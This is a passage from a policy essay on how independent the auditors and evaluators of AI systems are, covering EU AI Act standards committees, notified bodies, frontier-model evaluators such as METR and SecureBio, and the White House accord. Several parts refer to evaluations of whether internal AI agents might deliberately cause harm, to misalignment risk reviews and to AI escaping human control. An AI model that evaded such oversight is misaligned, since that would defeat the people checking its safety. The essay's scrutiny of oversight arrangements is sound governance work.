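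The Commission examined the standard and ruled it unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line to decide what to keep. The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, but none offered proof. Adopting international standards where they fit is also normal practice. About 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's are direct copies of international ones, which spares companies from meeting different rules in each market.

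In this case the safeguard outside the committee worked, because the Commission could refuse to cite the standard whatever consensus the companies reached. The Commission also decided to use its own staff to assess the AI standards. For earlier laws it had used the consultancy Ernst & Young, which works for technology companies and has people on JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft as a rehearsal and, among other problems, questioned whether the requirements were detailed enough. The European Parliament and member states can also object to a standard after the Commission cites it.

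### The complaint about secrecy

Participants in CEN and CENELEC meetings promise not to reveal the other attendees' identities or employers. The Commission must monitor the process, but it cannot see participants' employers either. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and consultants do not have to name their clients. An official checking whether one company had too much influence over a draft would have to look up participants' employers on LinkedIn, as the campaigners did.

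Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It asked for members' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes to be published, and for rules like those of the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that requiring such a declaration would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them expertise the committee badly needs. It also argued that the public's right to read EU law doesn't cover drafts, because they are not yet law, and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially, since they sell standards.

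The objection to banning conflicts of interest is strong, but it does not apply to the milder request to disclose them. The commercial argument does not seem to apply to a list of employers either, because people do not buy standards to learn who wrote them. The Commission also cited data protection as a reason not to publish the list, but JTC 21 could reduce that problem by making consent to publication a condition of joining.

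The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of their work. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press these bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which the Commission does not have to follow.

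The public can follow some of the work through a free newsletter coordinated by ETUC, which published the twelfth edition in December 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025)). Public-interest groups also hold some important posts. The small firms' organization leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC has led the task group on inclusiveness since the group began in 2023.

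### Late standards and a shorter procedure

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A small drafting group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote.

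These measures have drawbacks. The smaller group probably favours large companies, though its membership isn't public. People who have time to be "already active" tend to have an employer who pays for it. When a formal vote is skipped, the committee will also leave comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. If a consumer group spots a serious gap during the enquiry, companies could rely on the flawed text until that version arrives. Several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. But without standards, companies would have to guess what the law requires, which is hardest for small ones.

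By February 2026 the Commission had not cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2026 as the expected year for the first ones, which the Commission must then review. The Commission could write its own rules, called common specifications, if the standards fail or never arrive. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so for now, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

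Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the delay led the Commission to propose in November 2025 that they be postponed to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Companies that work on a standard can therefore gain from finishing late as well as from weak wording. This doesn't show that anyone stalled on purpose, since defining fairness or acceptable risk is hard, and public officials and civil society also argued over the drafts.

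### Who checks the finished system

For most high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own product against the Act's requirements, which is called a first-party assessment. No independent assessor examines the system before it goes on sale, although the authorities can investigate it later. A loose standard therefore matters more here than in industries where an outside examiner might notice that a product met the standard but was still unsafe.

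Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, face a stricter rule. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise they must use a notified body, which is a certifier that a national government has approved for the purpose. By finishing a standard, JTC 21 thus gives these companies a way to avoid an outside examination. AI in medical devices and similar products goes through the examination that the law on those products requires, which often involves a notified body too.

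The provider may generally choose any notified body and pays for the work, so this is a client-pays model. (When the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.) The Act does set independence rules for notified bodies:

- They must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors.
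- Neither they nor their managers and assessors may take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent those who do.
- They may not do anything that could conflict with their independence of judgment, and the Act names consultancy in particular.
- They must document how they safeguard impartiality and carry liability insurance.

The rule about competitors would have excluded many of the laboratories that CHAI wanted to place inside university hospitals. The Act also makes auditor shopping harder. A provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about approvals they have refused. A provider that fails can still apply elsewhere, but the next notified body will know about the refusal. None of these rules limits how much of its income a notified body may earn from one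 client.

Certifiers also help write the standards. The Act expects notified bodies to take part in standards work or at least keep up with it, and Corporate Europe Observatory found two JTC 21 members from DEKRA, a German testing company. Certifiers may prefer detailed requirements that are expensive to check, which would put them at odds with the companies they examine. But both gain from the present arrangement, in which the client chooses its certifier.

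### What companies add and what they cost

Companies have technical knowledge that a committee needs. For example, engineers who have built a hiring tool know which measurements they can repeat reliably and which records their systems already keep. This knowledge helps a committee write requirements that can be tested. A requirement that nobody can test is useless to a regulator, and the Commission, in its checklist for standards, asks for tests that others can reproduce. Companies are also the main users of the finished standard and are more likely to apply one that fits how they work.

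Excluding interested companies would also have serious drawbacks. Powell argued in the Hydrolevel case that without ASME's volunteers, people would have to learn about boiler safety from their own accidents or pay for another government agency. In AI, the public alternative would be common specifications, and the Commission would need to find the staff to write them. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 in early 2026, and they took no part in drafting.

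These are good reasons for companies to take part, but they do not justify a majority, secret affiliations or control of the first draft. JTC 21 could limit companies' share of the drafting groups and of national delegations, as Congress did with accountants on the PCAOB. A limit would work only if someone paid other people to fill the remaining seats. Members would also have to disclose their employers and clients, because companies could otherwise get around the limit by sending consultants.

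Companies' expertise also covers only part of the work. An engineer can explain how to measure the gap between a tool's error rates for men and women, but deciding how large a gap the law should tolerate is a political choice, and the engineer's employer has a stake in the answer. *Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, describes a dilemma that some commentators see for standards bodies. The bodies can settle such questions themselves, which they arguably lack the legitimacy to do, or seek a consensus that may not exist among opposed interests.

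Legislators could set the thresholds and leave the methods to the committee. They would still need information from the companies, because a sensible threshold depends on what is achievable, and the companies hold much of that knowledge. The Commission could ask them for this evidence publicly, in an open consultation, and then set the thresholds itself.

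## Outside evaluators of frontier AI: money, access and the right to publish

General-purpose models fall outside JTC 21's standards. A small group of evaluators does much of the outside checking of the most capable ones. These organizations test AI models or review a developer's safety work by agreement with the developer. Some of the best known take no money from the companies they examine, so they appear to have less of a conflict of interest than a rating agency or an accounting firm. But they can do little unless a developer gives them access, and developers have usually kept some control over what the evaluators publish.

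### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. It is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for this work, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Developers do give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure and sell a model's use. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they amount to a modest payment in kind.

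In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot study of whether the AI agents they use internally might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

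SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks, tests models' biological capabilities and how well their safeguards hold before developers release them, most recently for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It asks some for-profit developers to cover its costs and takes no money from others. Transluce, another nonprofit, publishes evaluations of how models behave, including one on mental health. Apollo Research also tests frontier models.

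Developers also hire commercial firms. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). This is the client-pays model, and Anthropic conceded in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that losing Anthropic's fees would probably have little effect on it. Arthur Andersen could also have absorbed the loss of Enron's fees, but the partners who ran that account depended on them heavily.

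Governments also have evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) includes the European Union and nine countries, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. Public bodies have no fee to lose, but they may have other interests. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now describes outside evaluators as crucial to "trusted adoption" of advanced AI. A government that wants businesses to adopt AI has some reason to prefer reassuring results, though less than a developer has. Government testers also need the developer's permission unless a law compels access.

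Developers therefore mostly decide who examines them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, says outside assessments complement its members' internal ones and can help to confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts". The members judge which contexts are appropriate. Outsiders need assessments that can also contradict a claim, and METR has published one that came close to doing so.

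In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It criticized one part of that evidence, a survey of how staff used the model, for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and it published its original review alongside an updated one that allowed for the corrections. Readers could therefore see METR's initial criticisms, whereas they cannot see the PCAOB's draft inspection reports.

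### The evaluators' own standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1, according to Transluce's *Governance*. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist. Evaluators wrote it to govern their own work, much as companies' employees on JTC 21 write requirements for their employers' products. The evaluators know from experience where the pressure on them comes from, but they also have an interest in a standard they can already meet.

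AEF-1 covers access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. Under section 2.2, the developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Under section 2.4, the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The checklist also includes specific questions, such as whether staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time. In effect, evaluators may keep ties that fall short of developer control if they disclose them.

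SecureBio helped develop AEF-1 and has published a detailed account of how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model without safety filters, to learn what the model could do if someone got around them. It tells readers when it did not have enough access to judge a model properly. It chooses its own methods and writes its own public report, which it publishes next to the developer's so that nobody can take its findings out of context.

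SecureBio discloses whether it received funding and never accepts funding that depends on the results. This rule removes the most direct financial pressure, but an evaluator paid a flat amount for its costs can still want repeat business, as the credit rating agencies did.

Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they have no authority to redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone cause harm, and it states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

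SecureBio also keeps a set of test questions that it shares with no outside party, a practice somewhat like the back-checks in Gujarat. If a model does much better on questions that others have seen than on the private set, its higher scores may have come from training on the test.

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its staff and systems. The Forum answered with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. Some of its conditions are stricter than the provisions of AEF-1 on control:

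- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it.
- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own senior risk assessors, and be able to talk to relevant staff one to one.
- A company may ask for redactions only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
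- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such findings.

Accenture would fail the condition on commercial business if it also had large contracts with Anthropic. But the letter is not binding, and each evaluator still has to negotiate these terms with the company it wants to examine.

### Ties that AEF-1 does not ask about

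The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published two blog posts criticizing the Forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between its twelve members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy before becoming chief executive of Guidelight, one of the organizations Bak-Coleman examines. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was a founding adviser to Transluce. He signed the Forum's letter as co-founder of the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain business if outside evaluation became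 common.

These ties matter, but it is hard to say which way they might bias findings. A donor who owns part of a developer might prefer mild findings because they gain when its value rises, while one who gives because they think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. Bak-Coleman's argument is mainly about structure and public trust, not individual motives. METR's policy on conflicts of interest includes a test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applies it by asking how people would feel about inspectors of BP and Shell who relied on donations from a charity with ties to the oil industry. METR wrote the test for staff working on an assessment, so applying it to funding stretches it, but a reader could reasonably ask the same question about a large donor.

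The only reply to the first post that Bak-Coleman reports came from people involved in the Forum, who pointed to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then read the standard more closely and argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that it has serious gaps. The checklist question is whether staff "simultaneously" work for the developer, so an evaluator who left the company last month or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

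Two of Bak-Coleman's examples differ in seriousness. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention the earlier job. Readers would want to know about it, and certifiers of management systems generally have to wait two years before using someone who has advised the client. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI manipulating people's opinions, and the company lists Hewitt as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated the same model. Hewitt's conflict is weaker because the two projects dealt with different questions.

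Bak-Coleman is right about the wording of the checklist, but section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose any relevant potential conflict, whether or not the checklist has a question about it. A recent job at the developer would normally count, and so would a donor's large stake in a developer or a sibling who works there, which Bak-Coleman says the checklist would also miss. However, evaluators decide for themselves what is relevant, which weakens the requirement. The Forum could fix much of this by adding questions about the past few years, pending job offers and major donors' holdings. This would take little effort, and most of its members would probably have something to declare.

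Disclosure would not settle how an evaluator should handle staff who used to work at AI companies. A small evaluator cannot easily do without them, because few other people know how the companies work, but it could keep them off evaluations of their former employers for a year or two.

### Who decides what the public may read

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that the two companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

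The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working in their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals. The fear is reasonable, because METR alone has examined internal models at four competing developers within the same month, and someone who has seen how one developer trains its models still has that knowledge when working at the next. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

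Observers might protect secrets, but they would also make it harder for staff to speak freely. An engineer who doubts a safety claim has good reason to keep quiet if the observer is a colleague. Having observers present would defeat the Forum's condition that evaluators should be able to talk to staff candidly and one to one.

Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, how much a developer's own AI speeds up its research is commercially valuable information, and it is also central to judging whether the technology is getting out of control. A company may therefore redact the same paragraph to protect a trade secret or to hide bad news.

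Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members received company equipment and a workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use these tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

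### METR's November report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published two reports on Anthropic. The longer project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI itself. METR disclosed an unusual amount about how it did the work, so readers can see where Anthropic had influence on the assessment.

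Anthropic chose its own evaluator by inviting METR. The company paid METR no fee but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's time. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

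Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Most of the work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access in October, so the assessment isn't a full test of that arrangement.

One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites this as an example of a gap in AEF-1, because METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. That answer was correct, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report. METR therefore disclosed a conflict that the checklist did not cover, but it let the person work on the assessment, which a stricter rule would have prohibited. Readers who know that one member of a small team may soon work for the company can discount the findings a little,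 but they cannot tell which judgments that person influenced.

METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies mostly on an index of benchmark scores, which grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

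A finding that leaves so much room for judgment is open to the unconscious bias that Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described in financial auditors. But it is not clear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and faster progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators. Amodei had also called in September for the industry to slow down.

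Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

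Readers are therefore in much the same position as users of a certificate, who see the verdict but not the audit, except that METR has told them roughly what is missing. This would matter less if evaluators had settled methods, as financial auditors do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so outsiders need to see the evidence and argue about it. METR's account supports this. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it.

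METR's other report that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewed what Anthropic had published on the same subject in August. METR agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR could write its review because it had read a private version of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, considered this more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of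 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Someone who had read only the public report could not have made this criticism, so METR's access was useful even with heavy redactions.

METR has worked under several sets of terms in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies approved which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's own summary. The most restrictive terms applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR agreed to write before Anthropic announced its new policy.

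| METR's publication | What developers could do | What they redacted |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Decide which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose | Nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Veto publication and redact any part | Nothing |
| Assessment of research speed, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

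Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, although it had the power to stop publication altogether. It redacted a great deal from the November team's report, over which it had less power. The likely reason is that the October review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team had seen interviews, staff data and results from unreleased models. An evaluator with deeper access collects more that the company will want to keep secret, so better access may lead to better conclusions but leave a smaller share of the evidence public.

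Anthropic did not use its veto, but the veto could still have affected the review. METR made minor wording changes and clarifications after Anthropic's feedback, and it reports that none of its conclusions changed. But a reviewer who knows that the company under review can block publication may choose milder words from the start, and no disclosure would reveal that.

### OpenAI's assessor and its three dismissed researchers

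In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that section 2.2 of AEF-1 forbids control only by the developer being assessed, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaking that rule. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under section 2.4 but could continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

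Unlike most conflicts of interest in auditing, this one gives the examiner a reason to be harsh, because a rival of the company it examines is among its owners. OpenAI could also use the connection to dismiss a sound finding, and it has to trust Goodfire with secrets that Anthropic would like to know. OpenAI chose Goodfire anyway, which suggests it was not very worried, though few other firms may have had the same skills.

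Other fields have stricter rules on competitors, and so does the EU's AI Act for notified bodies. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with ties to a competing drug company join the discussion of a guideline, but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Under a similar rule, Goodfire could examine the internals of OpenAI's models, but another assessor would judge whether the safeguards were adequate. The Forum's letter goes partly in this direction because its ban on ownership covers all frontier AI companies. But the Forum set no percentage, so it is unclear whether a minority stake like Anthropic's would count.

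Embedded assessors depend on the people they interview, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely employees can talk. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

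The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported hearing that the problem was the manner of communication. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

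Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about what employees share and how, and an employee can break it while trying to help an evaluator. Outsiders cannot judge without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Whatever the facts, other employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving contact with an outside evaluator, and some will probably say less in interviews.

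The Forum's letter addresses only part of this problem. It includes a condition on one-to-one conversations with employees, but its protection against retaliation covers only evaluators. An evaluator could ask a developer to state in writing what its staff may discuss, and to promise not to punish anyone for answering questions within those limits.

### How access binds an evaluator that takes no fee

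Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot address the prospect of future access, which an evaluator may want to protect by going easy on a developer now. The formula for when an evaluator gains by shading a report, q × F > p × L, still applies even though F stands for future fees and METR receives none, because access is also valuable. An evaluator needs it to do its research, attract staff and persuade donors that their money achieves something.

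Consider a hypothetical evaluator that raises $8 million a year in donations, mainly because four developers let it examine their models. If losing access to one of them would reduce its donations by a quarter, that access is worth $2 million a year to the evaluator, even though the developer pays it nothing. If the evaluator thinks a harsh report has a 20% chance of ending that access, publishing the report has an expected cost of $400,000 a year.

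The confidentiality measures that Reuters described could make this much worse. If embedding staff at one developer barred the whole evaluation organization from working at any other, all $8 million would depend on a single company. The same 20% chance of exclusion would have an expected cost of $1.6 million a year, four times as much. Barring only the individual staff would protect most of the same secrets without this effect.

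The pressure may be weaker than these sums imply. A company that expels an evaluator after a critical report attracts attention, especially if it has publicly promised to welcome outside scrutiny. Anthropic gave METR more access in October, five months after METR had called the evidence in its risk report inadequate. This is a single case, from a time when Anthropic wanted to be seen as open, but it suggests that the chance of exclusion was low.

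A nonprofit evaluator also has much to lose if it is caught softening a report, because it has little to offer donors except its credibility. In a small organization, unlike at Andersen, the people who would soften the report are largely the people who would suffer for it. An evaluator who is about to take a job at the developer is an exception, so job talks during an assessment deserve a stricter rule than disclosure.

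A developer can also show displeasure in milder ways than expelling an evaluator. It can answer questions slowly, approve fewer interviews or insist on broader redactions next time, any of which can look like ordinary caution about trade secrets. An evaluator that expects this may soften its wording or avoid the subject that would annoy the company most. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because most of the evidence is confidential.

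## Who would oversee frontier AI auditors: the White House accord, an industry standards body and state laws

Evaluators of frontier AI have so far negotiated their terms with one developer at a time. Governments and companies are now proposing more general arrangements: a voluntary accord, an industry body and several laws. Each has to specify who must be audited, who picks and pays the auditor, what independence means, who sees the report and what happens after a bad one, but most leave at least one of these questions open.

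### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. (Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" from the same day.) Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

The accord is two pages long and has four layers of checks, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

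1. The company has controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

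The outside auditor therefore examines the company's controls and does not necessarily test its models. The accord resembles the hospital AI certificates in this way, though a good auditor would probably want to test a model to see whether a control on it works.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines after its AI task force met the companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance. Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

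Under these deadlines, each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the controls the auditor will assess. An auditor hired that early may be asked to help write the standards, and would then be judging its own work. The board committees may also first meet before any auditor has reported, and would then be reviewing compliance based on what the company's own staff tell them. Companies will probably choose firms they already know, because they have only four weeks to find an auditor for work that hardly anyone has done before.

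Under the accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, so the client pays unless an auditor declines the fee, as METR does. The accord does not limit how much an auditor may earn from one company or give anyone else a say in the choice of auditor.

### What "independent" means in the accord

Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, writes in Fortune that the accord does not establish who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A company could, for example, hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable result. Customers might then mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

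Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would gain if the accord required the qualifications it already has. The gap is real despite that interest. The remedies Desai lists also suit an established firm: minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and outside review of the assessors' quality. None of them would change who picks and pays the assessor. An accreditation requirement might even exclude a nonprofit such as METR, which has no fee at stake but is not an accredited certifier.

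Besides leaving auditors' independence unresolved, the accord does not specify how deep an audit must go. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that should hold up even if a company tries to deceive its auditors. Under the accord, a company that commissioned three weeks of interviews and one that gave a resident team access all year would both count as having hired an external auditor.

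### Reports that go to the board

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to give the American people and customers confidence that the technology works as intended. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that he also said boards would independently review the auditors' reports. Under the accord, the reports go to the board committee, with no duty to publish them or show them to the government, so the public's confidence would have to rest on the fact that an audit had happened.

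The committee is loosely modelled on the audit committee of a listed company. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an audit committee hires the auditor, and its members may not take consulting fees from the company or be affiliated with it. The accord requires its committee only to be "independent", and the committee oversees an auditor whom the managers may have chosen.

How independent such a committee can be depends on who controls the board. Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November. Its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, but a separate trust, set up to protect the company's mission, can appoint a majority of the directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Directors who owe their seats to the trust have less reason to please the founders. Meta has no such trust, and Zuckerberg holds a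 majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

Even a board with formal power may not be able to use it. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. A committee member considering delaying a profitable model because of an auditor's report will probably remember that dispute, even though it was not about an audit.

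The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores a bad report. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The signatories agreed to keep meeting to develop standards and best practices, so for now the companies that are audited will also write the standards. The signatories also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

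The government can act against a dangerous model. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by putting export controls on them, then worked with the company to improve their security before they returned. Officials did this without an auditor's report, and the accord will not give them one. The administration has also been reluctant to share its own methods. In August it decided not to publish a voluntary framework for evaluating models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

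### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a more ambitious plan, an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), citing CNN in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. The idea suits the White House, which wants the industry to police itself. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that one official told Axios the top companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want".

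FINRA is a private nonprofit with much more power than most private bodies. Almost every firm that trades securities for the American public must by law belong to it, and it has more than 3,000 member firms. It writes rules for them, examines them with its own staff, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The members pay for this through compulsory fees that depend mainly on their revenue, trading and number of brokers. A firm cannot choose its examiner or lower its fees by complaining about one.

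Industry representatives sit on FINRA's board, and member firms elect some of them, with seats reserved for small, medium and large firms. But FINRA's by-laws require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside. FINRA does not publish its routine examination reports, but it publishes disciplinary actions, and anyone can look up a broker's record.

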